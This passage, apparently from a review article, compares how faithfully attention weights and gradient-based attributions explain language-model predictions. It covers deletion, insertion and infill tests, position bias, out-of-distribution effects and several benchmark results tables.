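| Llama, IMDB | 0.085 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.172 |
| Llama, SST-2 | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.189 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.209 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.086 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.185 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.265 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.156 | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.223 |

Attention does better than both gradient methods on the two sentiment datasets and worse than both on BoolQ. This holds for both models and both tests. Averaging across the three datasets hides this pattern. On Mistral's insertion test, for example, saliency averages slightly better than attention (0.140 to 0.143), although attention does better on two of the three datasets.

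IMDB reviews are long, like BoolQ passages, but attention leads on IMDB by a wide margin, so length alone doesn't explain why BoolQ is different. Gradients might suit BoolQ better because the model has to find the part of a passage that answers a question. But e-SNLI also requires the model to compare two pieces of text, and in ICE attention scores higher on e-SNLI for most models.

For Llama, saliency does worse than random in the deletion test on both sentiment datasets but clearly better than random in the insertion test. Redundant words in a review could explain why saliency does no better than random in the deletion test, but not why it does worse.

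The symmetry between insertion and deletion means that, for Llama's sentiment predictions, deleting tokens in order of saliency changes the answer less often than deleting them at random, whether the researchers start with the most or the least salient token. One possible reason is that tokens with similar saliency tend to occur together, so deleting them in order leaves more phrases intact than random deletion does. Huang and Chan didn't test this.

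The insertion test is the closer match to ICE because both keep the top-scoring tokens. On SST-2 the two studies disagree about gradients. In ICE, gradients have a win rate of 46.0 percent for Llama 3.1 and 47.4 percent for Mistral, both slightly below chance, whereas both of Huang and Chan's gradient methods beat random for both models. For Llama, the difference could come from instruction training, since Basu and Chakraborty used the base model. That can't be the reason for Mistral, because both studies used an instruction-trained version with seven billion parameters. The disagreement could also come from the prompts, which differed, or from Huang and Chan's scoring, which combined results over all rationale lengths and counted changed answers rather than comparing scores. But gradients evidently don't always do worse than random words on short reviews.

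### What explains the disagreement?

The direction of the test, meaning whether it removes or keeps the top tokens, may explain some of the disagreement between studies, but removing tokens doesn't generally favour gradients. Two of the studies ran both directions on the same models. In Huang and Chan's results, the direction never changes whether attention or gradients lead. In ERASER, gradients did best when the researchers removed the top tokens, and the direction changes the leader on five of the seven datasets, but always by a small margin. Chrysostomou and Aletras removed the top tokens and still found attention ahead. Direction can change the leader in a close comparison, and it can determine whether a method beats random. It can't explain the conflict over e-SNLI, because the ERASER and ICE results that disagree there both come from keeping the top tokens.

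There is better evidence that the task matters. Huang and Chan used the same two models, attribution methods and tests throughout, but whether attention or gradients scored higher still changed between sentiment and BoolQ. Their three datasets are too few to show which feature of a task is responsible. ICE's results show that the task alone doesn't determine which scores higher, since on AG News gradients beat attention by 9 points for Mistral, while attention scores higher for the other six models.

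Serrano and Smith's models with and without encoders provide the clearest evidence on architecture. They used the same datasets, test and gradients for both kinds, and attention fell clearly behind gradients only when an encoder had first mixed information between words. This supports the idea that a high attention weight on a mixed vector is a poor guide to what the model relied on. Mixing doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because attention scores higher than gradients on sentiment in current language models, which mix information between words through dozens of layers.

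The other comparisons between architectures change several things at once. DeYoung and colleagues added a BiLSTM and a new attention layer to BERT, while Chrysostomou and Aletras used the attention inside BERT-type models. Their results could differ because of the network or because of the choice of attention weights. The comparison between BERT and the larger models in ICE has a similar problem, because only BERT learned each task from labelled examples, and Basu and Chakraborty report a different measure for BERT.

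Training can change the result even when the architecture stays the same. Chrysostomou and Aletras retrained their models with a penalty that pushed attention towards words that a keyword-extraction algorithm rated as important. On MultiRC, accuracy stayed the same, but the share of tokens they had to remove fell from 0.40 to 0.19 for attention and from 0.40 to 0.30 for Input×Gradient, turning a tie into a clear lead for attention. On AG News, attention got worse and Input×Gradient got better, which cut attention's lead from 0.21 to 0.06. A result for one trained BERT model is therefore weak evidence about BERT models in general.

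Saliency and Input×Gradient give different numbers in Huang and Chan's tests, but attention leads both or trails both in every comparison. The missing detail about ICE's gradients is therefore unlikely to explain why attention leads on sentiment.

Where researchers take the gradient seems to matter more. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested Serrano and Smith's product of each attention weight and its gradient. The product needed fewer removals than Input×Gradient on all five datasets, for example 0.25 instead of 0.42 on Evidence Inference. Some of the advantage that Serrano and Smith found for gradients may therefore come from taking them at the attention layer. This can't explain the whole advantage, because plain attention still beat the product on three of the five datasets and tied on a fourth.

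It is unresolved whether to average attention over all layers, as in ICE, or use only the last layer, as Huang and Chan did. Neither study compared the two methods in the same deletion test. Both found that attention scored higher than gradients on sentiment, so the choice probably doesn't decide the order there. It could still affect the order on e-SNLI or AG News, which Huang and Chan didn't include.

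Even with the model, dataset and attribution methods fixed, which method scores higher can depend on the prompt. When Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 a shorter prompt for SST-2, gradients scored 55.2 percent and attention scored 43.4 percent.

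## Why do some rationales do worse than random tokens?

Of the 56 English deletion win rates that Basu and Chakraborty report, 18 are below 50 percent, and 14 of those belong to gradient rationales. Half of the 18 are above 44.5 percent, close enough to 50 that they could be due to chance. Others are clearly too low for that, such as the gradient win rates for DeepSeek on AG News (39.1 percent) and GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5 percent). Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their test doesn't show why a rationale fails. The cause could lie in the attribution method, the model or the test.

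### ICE's four examples

According to Basu and Chakraborty, gradients do badly because they favour function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", over the words that matter for the task. Their evidence is four SST-2 reviews that Llama 3.1 8B classified. In the reviews containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", "tender, heartfelt drama" and "fast, funny, enjoyable", the gradient method selected "a". In the fourth, which mentions "high comedy" and "poignance", it selected "uses". All four rationales had a win rate of 0 percent with both deletion and retrieval infill.

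Four reviews are too few to establish a general pattern. Even randomly chosen rationales would have a win rate of 0 percent on about ten reviews in 500, and on more if the reviews are very short. Basu and Chakraborty don't report how often gradients chose such words in the rest of the sample. And since "uses" is a verb, the four choices seem to share a position at the start rather than a word type. An easy check would be to count the position and word type of every selected token in all 500 reviews.

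### Position

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether attribution methods favour certain positions even when no position carries information. They gave random labels to sequences of 20 tokens, with 8,000 sequences for training and 1,000 for testing. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. Another mixed full stops with the words "the" and "table", and a third put different punctuation marks in a random order. They trained BERT and a newer encoder, ModernBERT, ten times on each dataset with different random seeds. Because the labels were random, the models' F1 scores were at chance level, between 0.33 and 0.55.

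Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token got the highest score in each test sequence. Without any bias, each of the 20 positions would get the highest score in about 5 percent of sequences. They measured how far the results departed from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for an even spread and can rise to 1. The table compares the plain gradient (saliency) with the average of the six methods they tested.

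| Dataset | BERT, gradient | BERT, average | ModernBERT, gradient | ModernBERT, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "table" and full stops | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The largest bias, 0.66, is a strong preference for the first token. The same model and method showed almost no position bias on the third dataset, where the gradients favoured particular punctuation marks instead. Their distance from an even spread over the marks was 0.56, the largest word-type bias in the study. So gradients can favour positions or word types that carry no information, but which they favour depends on the model and the data.

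Kamp and colleagues attribute this bias to the methods rather than the models, because different methods gave different results for the same model. That conclusion doesn't fully follow for gradients. A gradient is an exact derivative, so if it is largest at the first token, the model's output really is most sensitive there. Even a model trained on random labels can be highly sensitive to its first token, for reasons unrelated to the labels. *PosIR* (2026) found that Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a working model that turns texts into vectors for search, favours content near the start of a document, and that its gradients also peak sharply there.

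If a model relies on the first tokens of its input, a rationale made of them should do well in a deletion test. So position bias explains a low win rate only if the model is sensitive to small changes to the first token but can't get its answer from it.

Some evidence of position bias comes from language models closer to those in ICE. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, computed gradients for GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 as the models predicted the next word of a story from the ten words before it. The highest scores were concentrated on the first and last of the ten words. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports a similar U-shaped pattern in a different task. When Rahimi and colleagues averaged each word's score over all ten positions, function words generally scored low. This suggests that gradients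 selected "a" because it came first, not because it is a function word.

However, ICE puts an instruction before the review, so "a" is the first word of the review but not the first token of the input. None of these studies shows that gradients also peak at the start of a passage in the middle of a prompt. Researchers could test this by rewording the reviews so that the first word is an adjective and "a" comes later. They could also measure the win rate of a rationale that is always the first 20 percent of the review.

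Position bias may also be weaker in models that have learned their task. In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the same encoders to recognise passages about cause and effect, and the encoders learned to do this almost perfectly. Each passage had three sentences, which appeared in all six possible orders, so an unbiased method should pick each sentence position equally often. For ModernBERT's causal passages, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 for one method and 0.01 for another. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because they cover three sentence positions instead of 20 token positions.

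### Words that count against the answer

Attention weights and gradient norms have no sign, so a rationale based on them may include words that count against the model's answer. Such a rationale can lose to a set of neutral words.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test takes the token x* whose score w is largest in absolute value, removes it, and calculates the fall in the model's confidence:

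ΔC = s(x) − s(x without x*)

The method fails on that input if w and ΔC have opposite signs. Since attention weights are always positive, attention fails whenever the model is more confident without its most attended token. The table shows the percentage of inputs on which each method failed. The first group contains simpler networks with an attention layer, used mostly to classify texts. The second contains two transformers, the type of network that modern language models use, though both answered questions about images.

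| Method | Simpler networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Input×Gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention × its gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |

In the transformers, attention failed almost as often as random scores. The best method there, which combines attention weights with their gradients across all layers, still failed 21.2 percent of the time.

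Liu and colleagues also checked how much the sign matters. On AG News, attention failed 28 percent of the time. Giving each weight the sign of its gradient reduced this to 18 percent. The top-scoring token stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from better predicting the token's direction. Multiplying by the full gradient reduced the failure rate to 3 percent. Multiplying by the gradient's size without its sign gave 7 percent, so choosing a different token helped more than knowing the direction.

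More recent work points the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how deleting a segment of a prompt changes the answer's score, and found that attention was uninformative about this signed effect. It writes the effect as

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

where Δz is the shift in the model's internal vector and v is the direction in which a shift changes the score. A segment can cause a large shift and still help the answer, hurt it or hardly affect it, depending on the angle between the two.

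Ignoring the sign of a word's effect isn't enough to make a method worse than random, because random sets also contain words that count against the answer. Take a ten-word review in which every word has a different effect, and a method that is equally likely to choose the most helpful word or the most harmful one. The most helpful word beats 90 percent of random one-word sets and the most harmful beats none, so the method's average win rate is 45 percent, the same as for a randomly chosen word. To fall below chance, a method has to choose harmful words more often than helpful ones, or choose especially harmful ones. In Liu and colleagues' results, attention chose harmful tokens slightly less often than random scores did.

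If missing signs are a major problem, the win rates for individual texts should cluster near 0 and 100 percent. Another test is to rerun ICE with a signed method such as Input×Gradient. Huang and Chan's deletion results on SST-2 only partly support this explanation. Input×Gradient beat random scores for Llama while saliency didn't, but neither method beat random scores for Mistral.

### Sensitivity and contribution

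*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of the changes used to test it. By this standard, gradients are unreliable because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes. For example, an important word can have a small gradient because of saturation, and a word that can't support the prediction alone can have the largest gradient.

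Suppose a model represents each word in "very good film" by a single number, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is deleted. Call the numbers v, g and f, and let the score be

s = 0.5 + 0.1g + 0.2gv³ + 0.02f

"Good" raises the score by itself, but "very" only strengthens the effect of "good". The score for the full text is 0.82.

| Word | Gradient | Score if only this word remains | Score if only this word is removed |
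|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| film | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

A small change in "very" affects the score twice as much as the same change in "good", so a one-word gradient rationale would be "very". But keeping only "very" gives a score of 0.50, the same as an empty text, so it loses to both other words and has a win rate of 0 percent. Input×Gradient would also choose "very", since all three input values are 1, so this isn't a problem with signs. If the test removed words instead of keeping them, "very" would do better than "film", because removing "very" lowers the score by 0.20 and removing "film" lowers it by 0.02.

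This shows that the problem is possible, but not that it caused the low win rates in ICE. If it did, gradient rationales should do better when researchers remove them than when they keep them. In Huang and Chan's results for Llama 3.1 on film reviews, saliency rationales did better when kept, so something else must explain the failures there, although ICE used a different version of the model.

Gradients can also be unstable, so that a small change in the input changes the ranking of the tokens. *GrAInS* (2025) describes a remedy called SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several copies of the embeddings with random noise added. If instability causes the low win rates, SmoothGrad rationales should have higher ones. SmoothGrad would make little difference in the "very good film" example, where "very" would still have the largest gradient.

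More elaborate methods aren't guaranteed to beat random choice either. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that Integrated Gradients and similar methods can do no better than random guessing on some tasks, such as identifying spurious features. In the paper's own experiments, though, an attribution ranking beat random rankings on 91 percent of predictions when tokens were deleted and on 78 percent when they were inserted. Rationales therefore don't usually do worse than random, but they may do so more often in tests like ICE's, which start with little text.

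### Models that hardly use the text

A rationale can't explain much if the model gives the same answer whatever the text contains. Fayyaz and colleagues found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" on more than 80 percent of e-SNLI examples. They then masked the words each method rated most important and counted how often the answer changed, both before and after training three of their models on 5,000 examples of the task. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

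| Model | Task training | Attention | Saliency | Random words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | before | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | after | 43.7 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | before | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | after | 31.3 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | before | 21.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | after | 29.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 | 81.3 |

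Before training, masking every word changed none of the answers from Mistral or Llama 2. Attention did worse than random words for both models, but for Llama 2, masking the words chosen by attention changed about two answers out of about 300, compared with about four for random words. After training, attention and saliency beat random words for all three models. On a task of identifying medical occupations, both methods clearly beat random words even before training, when the models were already at least 83 percent accurate.

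Kamp and colleagues got a similar result with random labels. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every attribution method they tested, including the heavily biased gradients. Neither measure could distinguish a good method from a bad one, because the models had learned nothing to explain.

A win rate counts even small changes in the score. If a model hardly uses the text, these changes may be mostly noise, which should give win rates near 50 percent rather than far below it. GPT-2 is no better than guessing on e-SNLI with the standard prompt, but this alone can't explain its gradient win rate of 29.5 percent, because its attention win rate there was 64.0 percent. Reversed normalization could help to explain the low gradient win rate. If it reversed the comparison for every text and there were no ties, the win rates by raw score would be about 70 percent for gradients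 and 36 percent for attention, and attention's low win rate would then need explaining.

Model failure also probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's gradient win rate of 40.5 percent on SST-2. Its gradient win rate on IMDB was 70.2 percent, so the model evidently responds to the content of film reviews. Researchers could check for model failure by reporting how often a model gives its most common answer, and by recalculating the win rate using only texts that clearly raise the score above the empty prompt's score.

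### Artifacts of the test

Some of the 18 low scores may be below 50 percent only because of ties. Counting each tie as half a win would show how many.

Random sets may also have an advantage because they are spread over more of the text. Consider an e-SNLI example with eight tokens in each sentence and a rationale of three tokens. Of the 560 possible sets of three, 112 come entirely from one sentence, so 80 percent of random sets include tokens from both. Suppose the model needs at least one token from each sentence to keep its score high. A rationale taken entirely from one sentence would then lose to 80 percent of random sets, even if it contained the three most important tokens in the text.

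In that case, the random sets really would preserve the prediction better, but this wouldn't show that the method had selected unimportant words. Basu and Chakraborty don't report how widely their rationales were spread, so we don't know whether this affected their results. One could test this by comparing each rationale with random sets that are equally clustered, such as sets with the same number of tokens from each sentence.

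Huang and Chan provide some indirect evidence that signs and reversed normalization aren't the only causes. On SST-2, zeroing the embeddings of tokens with high random scores changed both models' predictions more than zeroing those with high attention, saliency or Input×Gradient scores. Their measure can't reverse the order of the sets, and it counts a shift in any direction, so a word that counts against the answer would also have registered as important. The wider spread of random scores may explain the result, but they didn't test this.

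They also found that most attribution methods beat random scores only when more than half of the tokens remained, and suggest that the model may need the surrounding words to do the task, or that the methods may rank the top words in the wrong order. ICE keeps only 20 percent of the tokens, so even a good method might do little better than random there.

These explanations may be unnecessary for the lowest scores in ICE. In the main results, Basu and Chakraborty report that GPT-2's win rates on French text were 15.8 percent for attention and 14.8 percent for gradients. In a separate experiment on rationale length, the same model's French win rates were 49.0 and 49.6 percent at the same 20 percent cutoff. They don't explain the difference, so it is unclear whether GPT-2's French rationales are far worse than random tokens or about as good.

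## How much does the result depend on how the test is run?

Replacing words with other words instead of deleting them changes attention's average win rate in ICE by only about two points. But it changes some individual scores by more than 20 points, and it can change whether attention or gradients score higher. The result also depends on the prompt, the length of the rationale and the language of the text. Many published checks cover only one or two models, and several leave out attention.

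### The out-of-distribution objection

ICE keeps 20 percent of the tokens and deletes the rest, so the model has to classify fragments such as "gorgeous seductive". These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts the model was trained on. The usual worry is that the prediction score falls because the text is strange rather than because it has lost information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this worry needs a stronger argument. For a single trained model, the cause of a lower score is clear, because only the words changed. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a model learns nothing from its data about kinds of input that never occur there. Its response to such inputs therefore depends largely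 on accidents, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To test how important a word is, the researcher replaces it with a mask symbol and checks how the prediction changes. The mask never appeared in the training examples, so the model's prediction for it is more or less arbitrary, and so is the measured importance of every word.

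To see how much this matters, Hase and colleagues trained some BERT models in the usual way and others by counterfactual training, which adds a copy of each text that keeps only 5 to 50 percent of its tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by just 0.7 points on average, but the explanation scores changed a lot. The table gives sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better. Anchors, an attribution method, looks for words that almost guarantee the prediction, and random search tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the best.

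| Method | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchors goes from well ahead of LIME to slightly behind it when the test is run differently. Hase and colleagues suggest that strange inputs make it easier to find sets of words that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. They didn't include attention in their comparison.

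### Do random sets cancel the damage?

ICE's defence is that the random sets are fragments too, so they suffer the same damage as the rationale. This is partly right. Suppose a fragment's score is the evidence e in its words, minus a loss c that every fragment of that length suffers, minus a further loss d that depends on which words remain. The difference between the rationale R and a random set Q is then

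s(R) − s(Q) = [e(R) − e(Q)] − [d(R) − d(Q)]

The common loss c cancels, but d remains and can change which set wins. If the rationale has evidence worth 0.30 and the random set has 0.22, the rationale should win by 0.08. But if the rationale is a scatter of words and loses 0.12, while the random set forms a readable phrase and loses only 0.02, the scores become 0.18 and 0.20, and the random set wins by 0.02.

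There is some evidence that d varies a great deal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, removed the top 10 to 50 percent of tokens from SST-2 reviews and measured the result's probability under the language model Gemma 2B. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99 percent of a sample of unaltered reviews. The table gives the percentage of such texts for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, with one column per attribution method. KernelSHAP fits a simple linear model to the effects of many random removals.

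| What happened to the top tokens | Gradient norm | Leaving out one token | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Hidden from attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Replaced with a mask symbol | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Rewritten by GPT-J | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Rewritten by Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Deletion made about 20 percent of the texts out-of-distribution when gradient norms chose the tokens and 81 percent when KernelSHAP chose them, although both methods removed the same number of tokens. Random sets of the same size can't correct for this difference. We don't know how large the difference is in ICE, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh removed the top tokens instead of keeping them and didn't test attention.

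For a version of Gemma that they trained on SST-2, hardly any text counted as out-of-distribution, however they altered it. This is less reassuring than it looks because, as they point out, such training erodes a model's general knowledge of language, so this version may have become worse at detecting unusual text.

### Retrieval infill

Basu and Chakraborty also ran their test with retrieval infill, which keeps the text at its original length by replacing each token outside the rationale with one from another text in the dataset. A blacklist excludes words that give away a label. Where deletion would leave "gorgeous seductive", infill might produce "gorgeous a seductive an". They call this an in-distribution alternative to deletion, which seems too generous because the individual tokens are ordinary but the sequence isn't. They don't measure how improbable the sequence is under the models.

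The table gives attention's win rates with infill. The change from deletion is in brackets.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.4 (−8.2) | 38.3 (−5.7) | 68.2 (+4.2) | 73.2 (+2.4) |
| LFM2 | 45.5 (+0.1) | 49.4 (−0.9) | 65.5 (−1.1) | 51.1 (−5.9) |
| Llama 3.2 | 52.7 (−0.5) | 91.8 (+20.5) | 42.6 (−43.8) | 56.9 (+0.9) |
| Llama 3.1 | 51.5 (−1.7) | 75.3 (+22.8) | 74.0 (−11.2) | 49.4 (+1.9) |
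| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 (−8.8) | 96.3 (+1.4) | 77.5 (+0.2) | 59.8 (−2.4) |
| Mistral | 56.1 (−1.4) | 89.8 (+6.0) | 67.5 (−3.6) | 42.7 (−9.0) |
| DeepSeek | 53.9 (−8.3) | 80.5 (−4.1) | 65.5 (+1.8) | 46.7 (−2.7) |
| Average | 53.1 (−4.1) | 74.5 (+5.7) | 65.8 (−7.6) | 54.3 (−2.1) |

Five of the 28 scores cross 55 percent, the threshold above which ICE counts a result as positive evidence of faithfulness. Llama 3.1 rises above it on IMDB. GPT-2 and DeepSeek fall below it on SST-2, as do LFM2 on AG News and Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Only the two Llama changes are clearly real, because the other three are between 5.9 and 8.3 points, close to the margin of error for a difference between two scores. Counting crossings also misses large changes that don't cross the threshold, such as Llama 3.2's rise of 20.5 points on IMDB. The median change is small, at about 3 points.

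Part of the fall on SST-2 could come from the randomness of the replacement words. Suppose a rationale would outscore a random set by 0.10, but the replacements shift each score up or down by about 0.1. The rationale would then win only about 76 percent of the time. Such noise pulls win rates towards 50 percent, and on SST-2 every win rate that was above 50 percent with deletion moved in that direction.

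On IMDB, infill gives a higher score than deletion for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded text, whereas infill preserves its length. This explanation fits the results for the two Llama models, which account for most of the increase, but GPT-2, LFM2 and DeepSeek scored lower with infill.

The most important change is for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. With deletion, attention scored 86.4 percent and gradients 83.7. With infill, attention fell to 42.6 while gradients barely changed, at 83.4, so a 2.7-point lead for attention became a 40.8-point lead for gradients. The replacement words can't simply have obscured the evidence, because the gradient score would have fallen too. The two methods must have picked words that are affected differently by the surrounding text, but Basu and Chakraborty don't show which words.

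For Llama 3.1 on the same dataset, gradients fell from 97.2 to 90.1 and attention from 85.2 to 74.0, so gradients' lead grew from 12.0 to 16.1 points. Basu and Chakraborty report that attention still beats gradients on SST-2 with infill. Infill doesn't always favour gradients, but it makes attention's advantage on e-SNLI look less certain.

Infill also has a weakness, because the words it takes from other texts can themselves hint at the label. Basu and Chakraborty audited this contamination. For SST-2, the blacklist blocked 49 tokens and missed 25 word fragments that hint at a label. For e-SNLI, it blocked 13 and missed 9. For AG News, it blocked none, and 18 topic words remained available. They estimate that at most 0.2 percent of texts would receive one of these unblocked tokens.

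That estimate is probably too low because it assumes four replacements per text and treats all tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 as equally likely. An AG News item of 36 words needs about 29 replacements, which alone raises the estimate for that dataset to about 1 percent, and topic words are much more common in news than the average token. In a check of 490 actual texts, 3.7 percent contained a suspect token, and the win rate on those differed by 3 points from the rest. With only about 18 contaminated texts, this comparison could have missed even a difference of 10 points. The effect on the average would still be small because so few texts are contaminated. A bigger concern is that the audit covers only listed words, and 49 blocked tokens can't include all the words of praise and complaint in SST-2.

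Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. They cite the four reviews on which gradient rationales scored 0 percent with both operators, and two configurations they call genuinely faithful, which scored high with both. But their only evidence that those two configurations are faithful seems to be the high win rates, so this part of the check is circular.

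### Masks and other replacements

Masking gives very different results from deletion in a model like GPT-2. On 100 SST-2 reviews, attention's win rate fell from 59.8 percent with deletion to 12.9 percent when words were replaced with a symbol for unknown words, and to 13.4 percent with a padding symbol. The win rate for gradients fell from 52.8 percent to 22.0 and 21.6 percent, which put them ahead of attention. Basu and Chakraborty say that masking makes such models produce degenerate output. If the output is nearly the same for every masked text, most comparisons will tie and count as losses, so these low scores don't mean that the rationales were far worse than random.

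Masks work much better in encoders, which learn to fill them in during training. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from SNLI and SST-2 texts in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy in BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. Masking tokens and hiding them from attention reduced accuracy the least. RoBERTa lost up to 4.7 points more on SST-2 with deletion than with hiding, and BERT lost up to 10.5 points more with embeddings set to zero than with masking. Averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words did worst, often by more than 10 points compared with the best method. Hase and colleagues take the loss of accuracy as a sign of how strange the texts were, but strangeness can't be the only cause, because plausible words can also point to the wrong label.

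Image researchers have the same problem, since they must replace the pixels they remove with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested over 15 attribution methods on the same image classifier and replaced the most important pixels with noise, a single colour, scrambled pixels or other fillings. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed greatly with the filling.

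They also proved that this happens in a linear model. Suppose the score is 3a + b, where a is 0.1 and b is 1. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 0.3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 1, so b matters more, as Input×Gradient predicts. But adding 0.5 to a raises the score by 1.5, and adding 0.5 to b raises it by only 0.5, so a matters more, as saliency predicts. Neither method is wrong, but they measure different properties of the same model, and the choice of replacement determines which property the test measures.

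The ranking in the insertion test was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a good sign. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images that were still far out of distribution, so the test mainly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again. ICE also keeps a small part of the input, so two operators may agree there because they share a flaw.

### Training the model for the test

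Another approach is to train a model on altered texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers remove the top-scoring words from all training and test texts, train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the removed words contained information that the rest of the text lacked.

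Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that retraining after deleting words measures a new model rather than the one that made the prediction. The new model can also learn to use redundant words that the original ignored. If the original relied on "gorgeous", the new model can learn to rely on "seductive" instead, which makes "gorgeous" look unimportant. A later version, Recursive ROAR, reduces this problem by removing a few words at a time and recalculating the scores. Both versions also leak the label. For example, if an attribution method tends to pick the last word of positive reviews and the first word of negative ones, the new model can tell the classes apart by the position of the deleted word.

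Madsen and colleagues instead train one model to accept masks from the start. They leave half of each training batch unaltered and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. On 16 datasets, this didn't lower RoBERTa's performance on complete texts. A statistical test of the model's internal vectors found the masked texts consistently in-distribution, apart from a few cases with every token masked. For each attribution method, they then masked the highest-scoring tokens step by step and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall under random masking. On SST-2, positive values mean that a method did better than random:

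| Method | Advantage over random |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 12.2 |
| Input×Gradient, sign ignored | 7.1 |
| Input×Gradient, sign kept | −3.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, sign kept | 31.8 |
| Leaving out one token, sign kept | 51.6 |

Input×Gradient did clearly worse than random even though the model had been trained on masked inputs, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the only reason gradient rankings sometimes fall below chance. Keeping the sign of the scores made this method worse but improved Integrated Gradients. On bAbI-2, a set of artificial question-answering puzzles, signed Input×Gradient beat random by 19.7. Madsen and colleagues didn't test attention.

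*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also fine-tunes the model on random masks, but it limits how much the test can remove. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 20 of them in the rationale, and the limit is 10 percent. To test sufficiency, F-Fidelity removes at most 10 random tokens from the 80 outside the rationale, whereas ICE would remove all 80. The limit ensures that test texts never have more gaps than the texts used in fine-tuning.

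The F-Fidelity paper tests its measure by adding more and more noise to a good explanation and checking whether the scores rank the versions correctly. On one image dataset, plain removal got the order largely backwards for one attribution method, with a correlation of 0.81 where −1 is perfect. ROAR did even worse, at 0.99, while F-Fidelity got −0.60. On SST-2 and BoolQ, however, plain removal already ranked the versions almost perfectly, so F-Fidelity had little to improve. This is some evidence that the out-of-distribution problem is less serious for text. But it comes from an LSTM, an older kind of network, and telling a good explanation from a noisy copy is easier than choosing between attention and gradients.

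Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity tests how the model would behave if it understood altered texts, while ICE tests the model that people actually use. Fine-tuning does change the model, but people don't use the model on fragments either, so its behaviour on fragments is also only indirect evidence of how it treats whole texts. Hase's and Madsen's approach avoids this problem if people use the mask-trained model for the task itself. That is practical for a small classifier, but few researchers can retrain a large general-purpose model. Madsen and colleagues leave models that predict the next word to future work.

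### Rewriting the words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid fragments by training a second language model to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label. They mask the 10 percent of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, then have this model fill them in with words meant to change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, they mask another 10 percent, and so on up to 50 percent. An attribution method does better if fewer tokens have to be masked before the prediction changes.

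With Pythia 1.4B as the editor, the average share of tokens they had to mask was:

| Model and dataset | Gradient norm | Input×Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained on SST-2 | 33.5 | 40.5 | 44.6 |
| Instruction-tuned Gemma, SST-2 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 44.8 |
| Instruction-tuned Gemma, AG News | 46.6 | 45.8 | 44.9 |

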